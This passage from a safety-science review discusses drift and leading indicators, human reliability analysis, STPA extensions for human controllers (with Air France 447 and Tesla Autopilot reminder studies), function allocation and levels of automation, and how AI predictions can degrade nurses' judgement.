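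In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) argue that safety theorists seldom turn their ideas into testable models, and that a single accident allows too many interpretations to overturn a theory. They give the example of STAMP, which they call almost exactly the same theory as in 2004, and they know of no case in which it and a rival systems model make different testable predictions. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that people tend to explain a major accident in hindsight as fitting the theory they already held, so even disasters don't refute it. In *Back to the future*, Grant, Salmon and colleagues (2018) reviewed the accident models of Rasmussen, Hollnagel, Leveson and others and found 27 shared principles, but left it to future research to test how far these can predict accidents.

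One answer is that the models predict the direction of adaptation, even if they can't predict when it will happen. Leveson, following Rasmussen, argues that adaptation is a kind of optimisation and not a random process, so it should be "predictable and potentially controllable". Someone who knew in 1985 that grounding an aircraft was expensive and that wear was hard to see could reasonably have made the modest prediction that the greasing interval would grow.

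Another answer is that hazard analysis only needs to predict hazardous states, not accidents. The forum post *hazardous states and accidents* points out that hazardous states are easier to predict, since an accident also requires bad conditions outside the system and several controllers that fail to keep it safe. A worn thread is a hazardous state, and mechanics could measure it. After only a year of flying, the manufacturer had reports of much more wear than it had predicted. At the aircraft's last wear check, in 1997, the play between nut and screw was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. After a more favourable reading, the airline put the aircraft back into service without replacing the parts. Technicians didn't have to record these measurements, so nobody could see a trend.

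Any safety case rests on assumptions, for example that mechanics will grease a part every 300 hours. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2014) proposes that organisations derive warning signs, or leading indicators, from the assumptions behind their own system. Earlier efforts mostly looked for general indicators, such as a maintenance backlog. Under Leveson's approach, an indicator warns that an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. In slides for the Flight Safety Foundation (2018), Thomas and Malmquist set out four steps: identify the vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan what to do in future. Leveson acknowledges that much earlier work on leading indicators had only limited success, and says only that her approach may do better.

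Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, observes that Rasmussen's diagram specifies no variables, units of movement or measurable boundaries, and proposes a way to supply them for software. One of his measures is the share of a program's requests that are retries of earlier ones. Retries help failed requests succeed but add load. In two test runs, this share reached 16.67% (100 first attempts and 20 retries), against a limit of 50%. It had just fallen to 16.67% in one run and just risen to it in the other, so the current share alone would not have shown the difference.

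Krasnovsky also separates a change in behaviour from a change in the limit. If the margin is the limit minus the measured share, then

change in margin = change in limit − change in measured share

When Krasnovsky cut the limit from 50% to 20%, the program came much closer to breaking it, although the program itself had not changed. The reverse happened at Alaska Airlines, where the permitted greasing interval kept growing. An aircraft could go longer and longer without grease and still comply, so a report on compliance alone would have shown no problem throughout. Krasnovsky's evidence is preliminary. He scripted the faults, the limits are administrative ones with no established link to a service breaking down, he did not measure the pressures inside the organisation, and he has not validated the method as a forecast.

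The objection is right about drift as a theory of accidents, which still mostly describes them. It is weaker against using the model to decide what to measure, because a greasing interval or a braking threshold is worth tracking even if nobody can predict when it will cause a crash. Researchers have not yet shown whether tracking such numbers prevents accidents.

### What to record about each controller

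Rasmussen wanted analysts to identify every controller that affects a hazard, then establish its objectives, its criteria for good performance, what it can control and what information it gets. He also wanted them to ask about commitment, meaning whether the controller's priorities are right. For trade-offs between goals, an analyst needs five entries, which the table lists for the braking software and for the people who planned maintenance on Flight 261's type of aircraft.

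| What to record | Braking software | Maintenance planners |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and limits | Avoid collisions, avoid needless stops | Keep aircraft flying, keep thread wear within 0.040 inches |
| Their order or weights | H = 1000 and F = 1, so a threshold of about 0.1% | Unwritten, but visible in how much checking they gave up for flying time |
| What changes them | Passenger complaints, new estimates of crash costs | The cost of grounding aircraft, years without trouble |
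| Who may change them | Any engineer with access to F, unless a safety review is compulsory | Committees of airlines, manufacturers and regulators |
| What feedback shows a change | A log of changes to F and H, and a count of signals between 0.1% and 1% that the car ignored | The current interval against the original one, and measured wear over time |

The weights are the hardest entry to fill in for people. It is more useful to find occasions when two goals conflicted, and see which one they compromised and by how much, than to ask them how much they value safety. Few would say they value it less than punctuality. The weights may differ between a quiet shift and a busy one, in which case the analyst should record both.

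Feedback has to reach the people doing the work as well as the analyst. Rasmussen thought that just adding a safety margin would often fail, because people adapt to it and use it up. He also thought that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps promoting them. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people learn to cope near it. For a mechanic, that could mean a chart of thread wear with the limit marked on it.

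Such a chart should always start from the value that the original hazard analysis assumed. A greasing interval of 1,200 hours is about four times what the manufacturer first recommended, but a chart that started at 1,000 hours would show it as a modest increase.

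## Human error rates and richer models of human controllers

Risk analysts seldom record what an operator wants. They conventionally represent the operator as a single number, the human error probability, which estimates how often a person will fail at a specified task. They produce this number using methods called human reliability analysis (HRA). Feary and Roth explain in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* that these methods estimate how likely and how serious human errors are, and how likely someone is to recover from one in time. The results go into probabilistic risk assessment, the most popular way of judging the risks of people working with automation in aviation, nuclear power and crewed spaceflight.

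### From tasks to a number

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator. The analyst splits a job into tasks, looks up a basic error probability for each one, adjusts it for working conditions and combines the results.

Suppose control-room operators must open a backup cooling valve when an alarm sounds. The probabilities below are invented for illustration and don't come from the THERP tables. The analyst doubles each one because the operators will be under stress.

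| Task | Basic error probability | Adjusted for stress |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and respond | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Pick the right control from a row of similar ones | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Open the valve fully | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The job succeeds only if all three tasks do, so the chance that the operator fails is

1 − (0.996 × 0.994 × 0.998) ≈ 0.012

A second operator then checks the work, and would miss one mistake in ten if the two worked independently. The chance of an uncaught failure would be 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.0012. But the two share a room and probably trust each other, so the checker may well repeat the first operator's mistake. THERP has five levels of dependence between tasks. At the "high" level, an error probability N becomes (1 + N)/2, which raises the checker's 0.1 to 0.55 and the chance of an uncaught failure to 0.012 × 0.55, or about 0.0066.

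The analyst enters 0.0066 in the fault tree under "operators fail to open valve", beside the failure rates of pumps and switches. This probability is more than five times the one for independent checking, entirely because of a judgement about how two colleagues work together.

### What the calculation takes for granted

To assign human error probabilities, the analyst has to know the tasks in advance. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off all electrical power across several reactor units, leaving the operators without the means to monitor and control the cooling. The planned procedures no longer applied. Feary and Roth describe how the operators used car batteries to run sensors and find out the plant's state. An analyst could not have looked up an error probability for that task, because nobody had anticipated it.

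The calculation also counts any departure from the expected action as an error. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew received conflicting instructions from a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller, and followed the controller. Ten years later, researchers found that crews might still disregard the automatic system and follow a human controller. This was sometimes appropriate, so the calculation would have counted some good decisions as errors.

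Finally, the calculation assumes that people carry out the job as the analyst divided it up. In the valve example, the backup supply might be river water, which would ruin expensive equipment. The operator might notice the alarm and know which valve to open, but wait because the main pump may restart. An analyst could add a fourth task, "decide to open the valve", with its own probability. That probability would depend on the cost of the damage, how managers reacted to the last shutdown and how confident the operator is in the pump, none of which a stress multiplier accounts for. Feary and Roth want human reliability analysts to search explicitly for situations that create goal conflicts and situations that no procedure covers.

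### Why engineers still want the number

If a backup pump fails once in 100,000 demands but operators fail to start it once in 150, spending money on a better pump would barely improve the system's reliability. Leaving the operators out of the calculation because their behaviour is too complex to quantify has the same effect as assuming that they never make errors.

Regulators also need to compare designs and set thresholds. In one American aviation scale that Feary and Roth reproduce, an event is "extremely improbable" only if its probability is below one in a billion per operation or operating hour. STPA finds scenarios but doesn't supply probabilities, so it can't show on its own that a design meets such a threshold. A rough number may be better than none, provided people remember how rough it is. Feary and Roth warn that estimates of the human contribution are often too optimistic.

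Later methods take more account of how people think. ATHEANA, which the American regulator sponsored in the 1990s, has analysts look for the contexts that would make an unsafe action likely. In Hollnagel's CREAM, from 1998, analysts rate nine working conditions, including the number of goals a person has to pursue at once. This is a step towards representing goals, but analysts can't tell from the number of goals which one the person will sacrifice.

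### Predictions against real crews

HRA has also been tested against how crews perform, and few safety methods have had a comparable test. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 licensed crews worked through simulated nuclear accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without knowing the results, and assessors compared the predictions with what the crews did. Reports from the American regulator, the NRC, cover nine human actions after the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. They also cover four actions after a loss of feedwater, the water supply that lets the steam generators carry heat away.

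Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) made the same kind of comparison on an American plant's simulator in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* that both studies were meant to identify the methods' strengths and weaknesses. When several teams had used the same method, the researchers also compared those teams with each other.

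Analysts did not all reach the same results, and the researchers wanted more consistent methods. They also found it hard to isolate the effect of any single working condition, because conditions interact and one can make up for another. For example, good training may hide the effect of a poor display. Such interactions are a problem for a method that gives each condition its own multiplier.

Fourteen crews are also too few to check small probabilities. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, there is only about a 1.4% chance that at least one of the 14 crews will fail. If none fails, the true rate could be as high as 19% at the 95% confidence level. A study of this size can test whether analysts pick out the hard actions and give the right reasons for the difficulty, but it can't distinguish a failure probability of 0.0066 from one of 0.0012.

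### Stringfellow and Thornberry

STPA's developers dropped human error rates. They wanted analysts to explain why an unsafe action would make sense to the person taking it, so that designers could change the conditions that made it sensible.

Stringfellow focuses on shifting goals and tries to turn Rasmussen's drift into something an analyst can look for during design. Her list of factors that commonly contribute to accidents includes assuming that goals are independent, ranking them wrongly, improving one part of a system at the expense of the whole, and judging risks optimistically when the evidence is uncertain. Analysts use guidewords, as in a HAZOP, but Stringfellow's concern the context of a decision. Her hazard analysis begins by listing the system's goals alongside losses, hazards and safety constraints.

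Of the three extensions, hers covers goals most fully, particularly the goals of organisations. An analyst using it on the river-water valve would be prompted directly to ask whether protecting the equipment could conflict with cooling the reactor. The prompt still doesn't describe how the operator's priorities would change from day to day.

Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, concentrates on how people perceive a situation. He adds two categories of cause to the analysis of a human controller, for a total of five. One covers flaws in detecting and interpreting feedback. The other covers "affordance", a term from ecological psychology for the actions that an object or situation makes possible for someone. For example, people can pull a handle, so a door that they must push shouldn't have one.

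Thornberry tried the new categories on the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed manoeuvre for changing altitude near other aircraft on the same track. He extended an earlier STPA of the procedure and found additional causes and some new unsafe control actions. He also says that the approach works equally well for automated controllers, which would be an advantage over methods that offer their richer prompts only for people. But neither addition deals with goals, so the analysis would give no more attention than before to a pilot who reads every instrument correctly but, to save fuel, accepts too small a gap.

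### France and Thomas

France and Thomas built on this earlier work because no extension was both widely accepted and easy to use. Their model of a human controller has three parts.

*Control action selection* covers why the person chooses an action, including their goals and competing tasks. The analyst also considers whether the action comes from practised skill, a known rule or working the problem out afresh, a distinction Rasmussen introduced.

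*Mental models* covers the person's beliefs under three headings: the state of the process, including which mode the automation is in; its behaviour, meaning what it will do in that mode; and the environment, including what other controllers are doing.

*Mental model updates* covers where those beliefs came from and why they did or didn't change. An operator may miss a change because it was hard to notice, nobody expected it, or there was no time to look.

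*A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) gives an example with a car that parks itself. A driver briefly grabs the steering wheel, which switches the parking system off. The driver doesn't realise the system is off and so doesn't steer.

### Air France 447

In 2009, an Airbus A330 en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals that blocked its airspeed probes. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law", in which the computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), an account of the French investigation, the captain had left the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls. The pilot flying raised the nose, the wings lost lift and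 the aircraft stalled. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

France and Thomas use the accident to demonstrate their method. The hazard is a loss of lift in flight, and the control action is "increase pitch", meaning raise the nose. They list four ways this action can be unsafe. The pilot may fail to raise the nose when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, may raise it during or near a stall, may stop before reaching the right angle, or may continue past the safe limit. They then build a scenario for the second case.

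| Part of the model | Scenario | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Control action selection | The pilot wants to climb because the sky is clearer higher up and manual flying should be easier there | None |
| Mental models | The pilot thinks that the aircraft isn't stalled, that normal law is in force and that it will prevent a stall | A more conspicuous sign of the change to alternate law |
| Mental model updates | With too little training in high-altitude stalls, the pilot doesn't expect one and takes its shaking for turbulence | Better training in such stalls |

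The cell is empty because wanting to reach calmer air is reasonable. The danger comes entirely from the pilot's false beliefs. An analyst can check this by imagining a pilot with the same goal but correct beliefs. A pilot who knew that the aircraft was stalling without protection would presumably lower the nose. The driver who is late for a flight is the opposite case, with no false belief to correct.

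The accident record is also more complicated than the beliefs in the table. According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, the pilot who wasn't flying acknowledged "alternate law protections" on the cockpit recorder. So at least one of the two pilots knew that the mode had changed, and a single mental model for "the crew" would hide this. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it, and that the cockpit had no direct display of the wing's angle to the airflow.

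Investigators had another explanation for many of the nose-up inputs. The pilot may have been following the flight director, a display that guides the pilot towards a pitch angle and that showed nose-up commands during parts of the stall (AIN, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, 2012). This explanation also belongs under control action selection, but the pilot would be applying a rule ("follow the guidance") rather than seeking clearer sky. It suggests a different remedy, removing the guidance when the data behind it can't be trusted. France and Thomas say that their scenario is only one of many possible ones, and the flight director explanation is another.

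*Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* objects to focusing on the crew's loss of awareness at all, and analyses awareness as distributed across the whole system of people and equipment. The France and Thomas model is compatible with this view as long as the analyst traces the pilot's belief back to the display or training that produced it.

A stall can involve a trade-off between goals, because lowering the nose regains speed but loses height. Close to the ground, it can be hard to avoid both of the first two unsafe actions on France and Thomas's list, since the climb that avoids a hillside may stall the aircraft. At cruising altitude the aircraft has plenty of height to lose, but a pilot who has mostly practised near the ground may still be reluctant to lose it. The model can represent this hypothetical scenario, but the analyst would have to think of it unaided.

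In practice the analysis covers the controller's beliefs more than its goals. Thomas's slides cover the mental model's variables, its flaws and flaws in how it is updated first, and the choice of action last. Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, applied the method to the safety pilot of a German research aircraft. The thesis has tables of the pilot's mental-model variables and of mental-model flaws for five unsafe control actions, but no matching table of goals.

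Identifying a human controller's goals takes some fieldwork. *A Trend Analysis of Human Factors Issues in UK Military Aviation* (Weedon, Cutler and Revell, 2017) reviewed 20 reports, of which 7 were accident or incident investigations and 13 were studies of normal operations. Very few people reported overt pressure from above, but staff felt under pressure anyway because they were highly motivated to get their tasks done and had too much work and too few people to do it. An analyst who looked only for a manager ordering shortcuts might have wrongly concluded that no other goal competed with safety.

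### Drivers who learned the reminders

Drivers of partly automated cars must keep watching the road, and the cars issue reminders when they seem not to be. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to these reminders. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, followed 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, while cameras recorded their hands, eyes and activities. Together the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed.

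At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by detecting small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it silently displayed an icon and a flashing light for up to about 15 seconds, then gave audible warnings. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers set off 3,858 reminders, of which 72 escalated past the silent stage and 16 ended in a lockout.

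| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that escalated | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The last row comes from the raw counts, which were 38 of 831 reminders in the first week and 9 of 1,113 in the fourth. It is in effect a human error probability for the task "respond before the warning escalates". By that measure, the drivers' error probability fell more than fivefold within a month.

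Drivers also paid less attention around the reminders as the weeks passed. In the periods surrounding silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Once a reminder stopped, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than they had at the start. They had learned how long they could look away and which actions would stop a reminder. In 126 cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

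Some of this behaviour was reasonable, because about half of the silent reminders began while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers were partly learning to satisfy a sensor that often failed to detect their hands. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, on drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

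The study doesn't show that the drivers' goals changed. They may have wanted to check their phones from the first day and later found a better way to do it without losing Autopilot. That would be a change of rule, in which they learned to get as much free time as they could without triggering the lockout. Detecting a change of goal would have required knowing what the drivers were willing to risk in week one and in week four.

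A more accurate mental model can make someone less safe. France and Thomas's method would have the analyst list what the driver believes about the car. By the fourth week, the belief "it will warn me, and a nudge will stop the warning" was largely correct. The belief that a short lapse does no harm may be false, but the reminders give no feedback that would correct it. An analyst who looked only for mistaken beliefs about how the system works would miss the accurate knowledge that drivers were using to get round it.

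The sample is small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. All the drivers were new to both the car and Autopilot, and there was no comparison group without reminders. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips. They also did not measure crashes, so nobody can tell from these figures whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. The reminders did work in one sense, since long lapses became rarer, and the researchers suggest that earlier and faster escalation might reduce the short ones too.

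IIHS describes a companion study of 29 drivers of a Volvo with a similar system, over several versions of its software. All three groups ate, groomed and handled devices more with the system on than off. In two groups, this behavior increased in the second half of the month. In the third, whose cars had an updated attention reminder, it didn't increase, but those drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. IIHS had also changed how it recruited drivers, so the update may not explain the difference.

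### Whether the extensions find more

France and Thomas deliberately kept their model simple so that engineers without a background in psychology could use it. This seems to have worked. Phillips and colleagues list several attempts to improve STPA's treatment of people and describe France's as a popular one. Stoll's thesis, written in Stuttgart, shows that people outside MIT can apply the model and derive safety recommendations from it. The model doesn't suit every system, though. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* objects that the model puts the human at the top of the control structure, as a supervisor, when a driver and a partly automated car often share the same low-level tasks.

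A method's popularity doesn't show that it finds more causes. Thornberry's re-analysis found new ones, but almost any second analysis of a system will add something, and he didn't have another analyst spend the same time on it with the old categories. Stringfellow compared her accident analysis with three established methods, including AcciMap, which grew out of Rasmussen's work, but she was evaluating her own method. The Air France scenario came five years after the investigators published their explanation, so it can't show that an analyst would have foreseen the accident.

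*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) extended STPA again, adding organisational influences on the controller, and applied it to a US Air Force product test. Montes compared the results with those of the Air Force's usual safety planning. He also went further in seeking outside opinion by surveying professional testers about the method's usefulness. Their opinions are valuable, but experts can judge a scenario useful even if it never occurs.

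The Halden studies offer a better pattern. In a similar study of STPA, several teams would analyse the same system before anyone had used it, some with plain STPA and some with an extension of it, and researchers would then watch what real operators did. The Tesla reminders would have made a good trial. A team given only the car's manual and the 15-second delay could have tried to predict what drivers would be doing with their hands by the fourth week.

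## Dividing functions between people and machines

Autopilot's designers assigned steering to the car and watching the road to the driver. Engineers call this function allocation: assigning each function of a system to a person or a machine. It determines which controllers a hazard analyst later finds in the control structure, and it can also narrow what the analyst looks for. If a driver's only function is to watch, the obvious failure is not watching, and the analyst may not consider that a driver could learn to satisfy the sensor that checks for attention without watching the road.

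### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The best-known aid to this decision is a list from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It gives six abilities in which people seemed to do better than the machines of the day and five in which the machines seemed to do better. The table shows eight of the eleven entries, taken from the full list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* by de Winter and Dodou (2011).

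| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Reasoning inductively | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgement | Doing many different things at once |

A designer who takes the list literally automates whatever machines do better and gives people the rest. In a car, the cruise control would hold the speed at 100 km/h because that is repetitive, and the driver would decide whether the road is too icy to use it because that takes judgement.

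Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than this. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and they recognised that cost, training and maintaining people's skills might also matter. Some of the entries are now out of date, since machines recognise many kinds of pattern better than people do.

The list also assigns each function entirely to people or entirely to machines. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation. At a low level, the machine offers a person several options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the top, it decides and acts alone. Sheridan and two colleagues later added four stages at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Hospital software could flag abnormal symptoms, diagnose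 the patient, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. A hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a doctor.

Engineers find these schemes useful because they have to divide the work between people and machines before they can build anything. Levels of automation, such as the car industry's six levels of driving automation, also give companies and regulators a shared vocabulary. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

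### The case against dividing the work

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", meaning solutions that make the original problem worse. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, summarise three. The more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator becomes. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, often without much support. A company installs a machine because it is cheaper or more reliable than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is working.

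Bainbridge's ironies concern the job that remains after automation. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, make a more general argument against function allocation. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) It can be set out in four lines, of which the second is implicit:

1. Function allocation compares people with machines, one function at a time, and gives each function to whichever does it better.
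2. This comparison predicts how the finished system will perform only if people go on doing their remaining functions as they did before.
3. Automation changes how people do their remaining functions, because it "forces people to adapt their skills and routines".
4. The comparison therefore doesn't predict how the finished system will perform.

When a person backs up a machine, the number of missed emergencies can depend heavily on how carefully the person checks the machine's work. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine misses one emergency in 100 and a person working alone misses one in ten. If the person checks as carefully as they would alone, the two together miss one in 1,000. If the person has come to rely on the machine and catches only half of what it misses, they miss one in 200. The designer could not learn which figure to expect by testing the person and the machine separately.

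The third line is the weakest, because a change in people's work may be small or even helpful. If it is usually small, the comparison could still be a decent guide. De Winter and Dodou defend the list on roughly these grounds, as an "adequate approximation". They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when the machine does it better. They admit that the list leaves out motivation, fatigue, time pressure, learning and much else, but think a theory that tried to include everything would explain very little. They also object that the theories critics prefer, which treat people and machines as partners, give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function and are hard to test.

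This is a good defence of the list as a theory of what gets automated, and de Winter and Dodou say that, seen this way, it is meant to explain past decisions, not to guide engineers. It is much less useful to a hazard analyst, because motivation, time pressure and learning account for most changes in how people weigh their goals. Someone could use the list to predict correctly that airliners would have autopilots, but it would not help them predict what the crew of Air France 447 would do when the autopilot disconnected.

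Michael Rayo, an engineer at Ohio State University, would like people to stop using this vocabulary altogether. In *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?* (Rayo, 2026), a post to fellow human-factors specialists, he says the phrase seems to be coming back as companies rush to adopt AI. He mostly excuses Fitts and Sheridan and blames the tidier version of their ideas that later spread among software developers. Many developers, he writes, treat a level of automation as both a goal and a description of how well a system performs, when it is only an upper bound on what the machine can do. He also wants designers to consider how people and machines move from one way of sharing the work to another.

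His point about upper bounds seems right. We can't predict how well a car and a bored driver will work together just from knowing that the car can steer itself on a motorway. His claim that the words themselves stop people from thinking clearly is harder to assess, and he presents it as a sincere belief, without evidence. Even if the profession stopped using the phrase, somebody would still have to decide whether the car or the driver steers.

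### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level or a later stage as more automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau. This statistic is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher rank on some measure, −1 if it always goes with a lower rank, and 0 if there is no relation.

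| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked but left people worse off when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. In six of the experiments, one version of the automation only supplied information, while another also helped to choose an action. In these six, the first figure in the table rose to +0.68 and the second fell to −0.90, although the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments. If it matters that people can take over when the automation fails, they should probably keep some part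 in choosing actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether any of this applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In another, more automation made no significant difference to air traffic controllers. In a third, it improved airline pilots' routine performance, but the experiment contributed no figure for performance after a breakdown.

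The two researchers then ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, with different degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

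Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is "degree of automation") that the experiment did not test what happens when the automation fails. A valve stuck in the simulator, but the computerised procedures kept working and could well have helped operators deal with it. They also object that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. The experiment had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect an effect. Operators' ratings of whether the automation left them out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern. Wickens and colleagues conclude that whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces is still an open question.

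The two sides partly describe different loss scenarios. In one, the plant fails and the aid works. In the other, the aid itself fails, perhaps by suggesting a wrong step. More automation could easily improve the outcome in the first and worsen it in the second, so an analyst should examine them separately. *Impact of Automation*, a further study of a complex control setting by Balfe et al., favours automation. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both disruptions and normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. add that a middle level might bring much of the benefit at lower cost.

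Levels of automation have also had a mixed reception among their intended users. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an American aviation report in which several airlines gave up rigid definitions of levels after trying them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle on and off in many combinations, which don't fall into a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

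### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

The experiments above mostly compare more automation with less. Dane Morey, Rayo and David Woods (co-author of the 2002 argument) instead varied how well the software performed, and describe the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient, on a scale that Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives as 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

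The participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both the prediction and the notes. They always had the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

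The percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI, so a fall can exceed 100%. If participants had rated emergencies four points higher on average without AI, a 100% fall would eliminate that gap. A 120% fall would mean they rated emergencies 0.8 points lower than other cases.

The notes might have alerted participants to a wrong prediction, but they made little difference when the prediction was also displayed. According to Rayo, the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away".

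This is better evidence for Dekker and Woods's third line than the lumberjack studies are. Nurses and software had complementary strengths, and the software did poorly on some cases that nurses alone found easy. On those cases, its misleading predictions cancelled out the nurses' advantage, although someone reasoning from a Fitts list would expect the pair to do well. Follow-up analyses suggested that nurses couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

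An average could hide these effects. If a correct prediction improves performance by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of their ranges, average performance improves as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions are misleading. This estimate is rough because the ranges describe the best and worst predictions, not typical ones. But a hospital that looked only at the average could buy the software without noticing that it made nurses miss emergencies they would otherwise have caught.

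The participants were mostly students, and they reviewed records instead of treating patients. The researchers were also testing an evaluation method they had developed themselves. Nurses who used the software every day might learn its weaknesses, or they might rely on it even more.

### Adding coordination to the analysis

A standard control structure can include both a nurse and software, but an analyst could examine each one's commands without considering how they affect each other's judgement. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson (2017) found that methods of safety analysis gave limited guidance on this. He argues that when several decision-makers depend on each other, safety results partly from how they coordinate. His extension of STPA became known as STPA-Coordination. In *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, Pennington,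 Johnson and colleagues (2025) apply it to teams of people and machines that make some of their own decisions.

In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used it on missions with several drones at once, in a certification programme of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observers had recorded poor communication, unclear roles, and mismatched intentions between operators and drones. All of these problems can occur even when every operator and drone is doing its job properly.

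For any two controllers that share a process, an analyst needs to know which of them may act, what each assumes about the other, how control passes between them, and what happens if they weigh their goals differently. Even analysts who are studying teams can easily overlook the last of these.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse an invented example from air traffic control. They model the person and the machine as two loops, each of which observes, interprets, decides and acts, and examine every point where one loop passes something to the other. In the example, AI software recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule to reduce the spread of delays. When an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, the software and the air traffic controller each work out where to fit it in. The controller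 can then accept the software's sequence or use their own.

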